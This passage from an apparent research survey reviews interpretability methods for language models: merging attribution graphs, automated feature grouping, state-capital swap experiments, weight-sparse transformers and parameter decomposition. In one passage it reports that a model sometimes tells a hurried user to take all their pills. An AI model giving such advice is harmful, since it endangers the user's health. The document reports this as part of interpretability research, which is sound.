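The result depends on how broadly we define the roles. If we had called the groups "Texas" and "California", the graphs would overlap no more than before. If we had put cities and states together under "place", the two steps would have collapsed into one, and the merged graph would look like a memorised shortcut. The merged graph also connects the state to the answer without including the facts themselves, such as that Florida's capital is Tallahassee. With only two graphs, we can't tell whether the shortcut is specific to Dallas or whether pruning removed a weaker one from the Oakland graph.

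### Grouping features automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Three teams have automated the work, each using different evidence about what a feature does.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what activates them and what they promote. Its features are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, *ADAG* computes two lists of numbers for each neuron. The first gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the five most likely next tokens. The lists trace effects across the whole prompt because nearby text often isn't enough to explain a neuron. Beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens accounted for less and less of what activated a neuron.

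Two neurons are similar if both lists match:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c+b_c}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons, $a_c$ is the cosine similarity of their input lists on prompt $c$, and $b_c$ is that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. If two neurons have similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs, the formula gives 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. If their outputs are opposed, it gives zero, which keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from neurons that suppress it. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researcher chooses how many.

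When neurons were sorted into 64 groups on a set of capital prompts, almost no pair in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output. Simpler clustering of the same lists produced such conflicts in 10% to 23% of pairs. The 64 groups were still not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19, where 1 means perfect separation.

On the Dallas prompt, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Setting the group "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", which is also the first word of a state capital, Oklahoma City, to 22.1%. These results fit the two-step account, but the "Dallas Texas" group may combine the city with the state, in which case removing it doesn't test the middle step separately.

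Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B. The procedure has four stages:

1. Write a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. Sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, using the descriptions, the prompt and the model's three likeliest next tokens.
3. Assign the remaining features in batches of 50, or leave them ungrouped.
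4. Merge equivalent groups, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

They ran this on 100 capital prompts, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The procedure produced a group for the right state or country on 97 prompts. On two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the procedure missed, and on the last it contained none. GPT-5 mini can easily work out that Dallas is in Texas, so it might name a middle step that Gemma doesn't use. This test doesn't measure how often that would happen, because all 100 prompts had a middle step to find.

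The interventions partly address this concern. Setting the middle-step group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that Gemma had answered incorrectly. But the procedure ignores the positions of features and the connections between them. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, observe how each feature responds when the prompt changes. A language model writes four or five test prompts similar to the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles:

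| Pattern across the test prompts | Role |
|---|---|
| Peaks on the same content word each time | Detects that word |
| Peaks on several related content words | Represents a concept |
| Is active diffusely, with no clear peak | Represents a relationship |
| Peaks on words such as "is" or "the" before a particular content word, from layer 7 onward | Promotes that word |

On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on "is", so from that trace alone it could be a detector for that word. On the test prompts, it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always shortly before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)".

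For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo automatically sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, and 53% of the influence from the input to the output passes through these groups. A human-annotated version has 21 features in five groups and accounts for 30%.

All three methods reduce the problem of feature splitting, but none detects that Texas and California play the same role. In ADAG, two neurons that never appear in the same circuit have a similarity of zero, so a neuron specific to Texas and one specific to California tend to end up in different groups. Patel and colleagues group each graph separately. Birardi and Paulo name each group after a word, such as "Texas", and match groups between graphs using a list of each prompt's city, state and capital. This matching relies on the researcher's knowledge of the task, much as Gurnee and colleagues had to choose character count as the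 variable to average by.

### Exchanging states between graphs

Once the groups have matching roles, Lindsey and colleagues' swap can be repeated across many prompts. Birardi and Paulo traced one prompt for each of the 50 states and tried the swap on all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. For each pair, they suppressed groups from the original state's graph and amplified the corresponding groups from the other state's graph. The attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, but they let these patterns change during the intervention, which tested the features under more realistic conditions.

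Gemma switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when the same number of features were chosen at random from the same layers. Another test compared the automatic groups with human ones by replacing each of the other 49 states with Texas, using Texas features from either the automatic or the human-annotated Dallas graph. The automatic groups succeeded on 40 of these swaps and the human groups on 38. The most influential features in the graph, chosen regardless of their role, succeeded on at most six.

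The 72.8% success rate is based on the best result for each pair across seven combinations of city, state and capital features, after a search for a suitable strength whenever the default failed. The random control used the same selection and search, so the large difference between the two success rates is real. But a researcher who had to choose one setting in advance would succeed less often. Swapping all three groups of features was the best choice for only 15% of pairs.

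A successful swap also doesn't always test the middle step, because some combinations amplify features that promote the new capital directly. If those features make the model say "Sacramento", we learn that their label is accurate, but not that the model gets from California to Sacramento the way the merged graph describes. Testing that requires swapping only the state features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California. Some failures may have little to do with the groups, since several of the hardest targets, including Nevada and Vermont, have capitals that Gemma rarely ranks first even without an intervention.

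Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on state capitals, then applied them unchanged to three other kinds of two-step question:

| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book that features a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
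| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

This is a fair test of whether the grouping rules transfer. They transfer for books, partly for products and hardly at all for paintings. A swap could fail because of a problem with the groups, the transcoder or the attribution graph, or because the model answers without a usable intermediate step.

### Stable edges and recurring features

In the merge by hand, we couldn't tell whether the Oakland graph lacked a shortcut or had lost it in pruning. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, addresses the pruning part of this problem. The method builds one attribution graph for one prompt, prunes it with several different settings, and gives each connection $e$ a stability score

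$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{\text{number of pruned graphs}}$$

The strict consensus keeps only connections with a score of 1. The pruning settings have to differ in more than severity, because if each one only removes more than the one before, the consensus is just the most heavily pruned graph. Parekh therefore used some settings with strict limits on nodes and loose limits on edges, and others with the reverse.

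Across nine such settings, the circuits for one prompt had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. The choice of settings can therefore make two graphs look different even for the same city. The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the union of all nine and kept 81% of the total connection strength in Gemma and 89% in Llama. In a patching test on 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus features from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as copying every feature in the union did, compared with 20% for a random set of equal size.

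This is good evidence that the consensus features matter on those prompts, but it isn't evidence that they matter on others, because every graph in a consensus comes from the same input. The Dallas shortcut could appear under all nine settings and be absent for every other city. A connection that the model uses for all 50 states could be weak enough to disappear under some settings in each graph. To test whether a connection is both stable and general, we would need to vary the pruning on each prompt and compare the results across prompts by role.

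Rephrasing a prompt is a small step towards generality. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) released a tool that pools each feature's score over different wordings of the same fact, but didn't evaluate it. Pooling could remove features that depend on the wording, but it can't show whether the procedure works for a different city, because the fact stays the same.

Their main method compares a prompt's graph before and after an edit to the model's weights that changes one fact. When the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, features for Paris disappear from the graph and features for Rome appear. Almost every feature changed a little, so they kept only those that changed more than features did on prompts about unedited facts. Over 500 edits, this filter kept 14.0% of features on the new answer's side and 3.2% on the old answer's side.

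They tested the selected features by patching them in the unedited Gemma-2-2B on 24 edits. Before that filter, activating the top 5% of features for the new answer raised that answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of the graph's most influential features. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well.

The edits also show that a feature can recur for the wrong reason. One feature that promotes French words recurred only in edits of facts about France, as expected. Another recurred in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, had no clear meaning, and was active at the position and layers the editing method changes. Friedman and Song suggest that it tracks the edit rather than any fact. A merge that kept the most common features would rank it above the French one.

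Network motif analysis, a technique from systems biology, compares only the shapes of graphs, so it doesn't require matching their features. It counts small wiring patterns and checks which are more common than in random graphs whose nodes have the same numbers of connections. One such pattern is the *feedforward loop*, in which A affects C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph has one, since Dallas promotes "Austin" both directly and through Texas.

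The counts don't depend on token positions or on which features stand for which state, so we can compare any two graphs. But we can't learn from them what A, B and C represent. Feedforward loops are common in attribution graphs for tasks as different as arithmetic and refusing dangerous requests, so finding them in both the Dallas and Oakland graphs is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The counts also describe only the graphs and involve no intervention on the model.

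### Predicting new prompts

The studies that did intervene on a model tested different claims, and most of their evidence concerns prompts they had already traced:

| Study | What they combined | What they changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Two graphs, matched by hand | Swapped state features |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons from many prompts | Set groups to zero |
| Patel and colleagues | Features within each graph | Suppressed or doubled the middle step |
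| Birardi and Paulo | Features within each graph, then matching groups from two graphs | Swapped city, state and capital features |
| Parekh | Pruned versions of one graph | Copied in features from another prompt |
| Friedman and Song | Graphs from before and after an edit | Activated or suppressed selected features |

The state swaps come closest to testing a merged graph, because 50 traces yield 2,450 specific predictions that nobody used to form the groups. But each swap needs a graph for both states. If we hadn't traced a prompt about Florida, for example, we wouldn't know which features to amplify to swap it in.

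Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of a prompt in which a hurried user asks which pill to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking all of them. Variants in which a group labelled "pills safety redirect" had more influence tended to have lower rates of harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70). Setting this group to zero on the original prompt raised the rate from 28% to 88%. The intervention shows that the group affects the answers to that prompt, and the correlation suggests that it affects the answers to other wordings too. But the researchers had formed the groups from the same 150 variants, so the correlation doesn't show how well the groups would predict the answers to new ones.

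In a stricter test for state capitals, a researcher would set some states aside before any grouping. They would then use the remaining graphs to write down the roles, the connections between them and a rule for finding a new state's features without tracing its prompt, such as choosing features that activate most strongly on the state's name. Amplifying those features on the Dallas prompt should make the model name the new state's capital. If this worked for most of the reserved states, the merged graph would have predicted something about inputs not used to build it.

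The rule would also have to cover the shortcut. If a model answers partly from memory for famous cities, removing the state features should lower the probability of "Austin" less for Dallas than for a small town in Texas. In Llama, "Austin" still had a probability of 52.7% after Arora and colleagues removed the "Dallas Texas" group. The shortcut could explain this, but so could Texas neurons that the grouping missed. Repeating the ablation on several Texas cities would help tell these explanations apart.

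## Sparse and decomposed weights: circuits that do not start from one input

A merged graph contains only features from prompts that researchers have already traced. A circuit made of weights doesn't have this limitation, because a network's weights are the same for every input. For modular addition, researchers could read part of the algorithm directly from the weights. This is harder in language models, where each weight matrix takes part in many unrelated computations and interference obscures the virtual weights between transcoder features. To get around this, researchers can train new networks with very few connections or split an existing network's weights into simpler parts.

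### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in every matrix. They gradually reduced the share they kept, down to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, called channels, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many channels.

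They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than heads and MLP blocks. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

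Every node has a switch with one setting for all prompts and all token positions. A training procedure adjusts the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. Turning a node off replaces its activation with its mean over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, or roughly 86% probability for the right answer. At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, network that predicted code equally well.

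Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered numbers.

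### Closing a string

In Python, a piece of text can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One acts as a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other acts as a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
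2. A later attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and attends where they match. The query is a positive constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's value to the current token. A positive value promotes a closing double mark, and a negative value promotes a single one.

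A trace of one double-quoted string would contain only the positive value. The circuit covers both kinds of string because the same nine weights produce both answers.

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient and necessary. When they froze every node outside a circuit at that node's average value, the model could still do the task. When they froze only the circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply. They also used activation patching to check their descriptions of the nodes.

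The constant query is a slight simplification. Fixing it at one value across all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so the simplification loses a little under a fifth of what the head contributes. Some of the nodes have the same meaning outside the task. For example, one is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, and other nodes are less consistent.

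### Counting brackets and tracking variables

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the earlier tokens. A second head then applies a threshold to the average. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the rule works on short lists but fails on some others:

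| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. This is better evidence than a low task loss because the circuit predicted specific errors on inputs unlike those used to find it. However, the researchers did some simplifying by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate.

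Gao and colleagues could only partly explain a third circuit. When a variable called "current" appears again in a program, the model should continue with ".add" if the variable was set to an empty set and with "+=" if it is a string. They believe one head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the new position. This explains the route the information takes, but the circuit doesn't separate cleanly into a few units with clear meanings. The variable also has the same name in every prompt, so the evidence doesn't cover programs where the model must distinguish several variables.

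### Pruned circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and their advantage on the third was less consistent. But the pruning could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. One test counted "is" as the correct continuation after a sentence about a man and "when" as the correct one after a sentence about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

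Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits took the opposite of the second person's gender, which fails whenever both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using something closer to matching the first person's gender.

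Some nodes changed their function after pruning. For example, one responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. Normalisation may be part of the cause, because it magnifies the little that remains in the residual stream after pruning. Freezing the normalisation at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It improved their performance on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

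Drori regards these results as evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. These results also don't refute the quotation-mark circuit. Drori set pruned nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The bracket circuit has additional support because its predictions held in the unpruned model. Without such tests, a small circuit with a low task loss could describe a procedure that the pruning created.

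### Splitting the weights of a trained network

*Parameter decomposition* starts from an ordinary trained network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights into components so that the ones needed on any single input have the shortest possible description. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into simple *subcomponents*:

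$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. The subcomponents are the same for every input, but an input may need only a few of them. Small auxiliary networks estimate the *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent on input $x$, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

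$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1-g_c(x))\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays fully on, while an unneeded one can have any strength from zero to full. Leaving out scaling factors and an extra term that masks one layer at a time, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big\|^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f_{\text{masked}}(x), f(x)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

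The first term makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. The $D$ in the second term measures how far the masked network's output is from the original's. The third term keeps the importances low, so that each input needs few subcomponents. The constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $p$ set the balance.

The random masks rule out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Suppose a layer doubles its input, so its only weight is 2, and there are three possible inputs. A lookup table could have a separate component of weight 2 for each input, plus a leftover component of −4 so that the components sum to 2. If we switch on only the component assigned to an input, the output is correct. But if a random mask also switches on half of another input's component, the weight becomes 3 and the output is wrong. The correct decomposition avoids this error because it has only one component, of weight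 2, so there are no others for a mask to switch on.

Masks also expose parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, an ordinary ablation that removes both leaves the logit unchanged, so neither would seem to matter. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3.

The 2025 method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks its developers tried. One of them compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them, with an extra layer in the middle that copies its input unchanged. The original method had been unmanageably difficult to apply to that network.

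### A language model in 10,000 parts

As of late 2026, the largest language model that researchers appear to have fully decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's 24 weight matrices (all except those for the vocabulary) into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were ever needed, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

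They added a penalty that discourages subcomponents from doing several unrelated jobs. They also supplemented the random masks with an *adversarial* search for the masks that most disrupt the output. Like a compact proof, this search considers the worst case, but it may fail to find it, so it provides no guarantee.

The purpose of the stricter test is to make explanations of single inputs combine correctly. Suppose input $x_1$ needs the set of subcomponents $S_1$, and $x_2$ needs $S_2$. If everything outside each set really is unneeded on that input, then

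$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

so one larger circuit explains both inputs. In principle, researchers could continue merging until they had covered the whole training distribution.

The decomposition isn't yet robust enough to rely on. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. A 20-step search disrupted the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search raised the divergence to 25. Complete robustness may not be desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that play almost no role. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

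An example shows what the stricter test changes. The model continues "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction with and without the adversarial search:

| Circuit found | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with only these on | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
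| Without it | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents have a simple explanation. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb and promotes pronouns. The small circuit also works on a new prompt, predicting "her" after "The lady lost", but it is incomplete because it leaves out whatever suppresses competing predictions in the full model. Nobody has explained all 150 subcomponents in the larger circuit.

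For "The prince lost", the larger circuit has 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in this one at the same positions, including those that detect the verb. This overlap is much easier to find than a match between transcoder features, because the subcomponents didn't split into narrower ones when more were available. But the subcomponents that carry femaleness are missing from the prince circuit, so a general explanation would still need to match different values of the same variable.

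Some general patterns can be seen in the weights without looking at a prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues computed how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent at different distances between tokens. One pair interacts most strongly at short distances, across several attention heads. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others made little difference. Another pair links "is" to an earlier "it", even when the two words are unrelated and in different sentences.

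### Where many inputs are still needed

Neither approach works from weights alone. For the sparse models, researchers choose a task and prune on batches of 64 pairs of prompts. To judge whether someone could find the same circuits without a task, Gao and colleagues counted the edges between a circuit's main parts and the rest of the network:

| Task | Edges to follow | Tracing the circuit without task data |
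|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | Probably possible |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Perhaps difficult |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the account | Probably difficult |

Parameter decomposition doesn't require a task, but it learns the subcomponents and their importances from the training text. A subcomponent that seems unneeded could matter on a kind of text that was rare or absent in training. Even the signs of the interaction strengths for attention come from average activations on data. Bushnaq and colleagues still used attribution graphs for single prompts to follow a computation from input to output.

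In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights on many samples of text like that used in training. They removed a weight, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if the loss is 2.00 normally, 2.10 without the weight and 2.02 with this partial restoration, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, if restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%, and if the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. The strictest measure also required good average results on ten new samples of text.

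| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

A reliable rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no such rule. For each weight that did, the test still supports a claim about that weight over a much wider domain than a single task.

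### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The low figures for dense models make it unlikely that researchers could read an ordinary network weight by weight. A sparse model's circuits could still resemble those of a dense model, and there is weak evidence that they do. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and that long nested lists also mislead dense models of similar ability. But some tokens are hard to predict by any method, and a model could fail on a long list for reasons other than averaging.

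A more direct test used *bridges*, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. The researchers trained the bridges together with the sparse model so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other. They then changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change had a smaller effect on another task, predicting a colon at the end of a line.

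The bridge experiments show that a simple map can translate between the two models' representations of the quote type, but the dense model could still use that information through a different circuit from the sparse model's nine-edge one. Training also pushed the sparse model to match this particular dense model, so the result is little evidence about sparse models trained on their own.

Parameter decomposition avoids the transfer problem because it works directly on an ordinary network, though so far only a small one. Arora and colleagues traced circuits on the neurons of ordinary models, so special training may be less necessary for finding good units than for finding simple connections.

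Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to be as efficient as dense ones. They suggest training a series of sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuit patterns in more advanced models. They also suggest using bridges to study a dense model on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. The first plan works only if the same circuits recur in models of very different sizes, which they consider plausible but haven't established.
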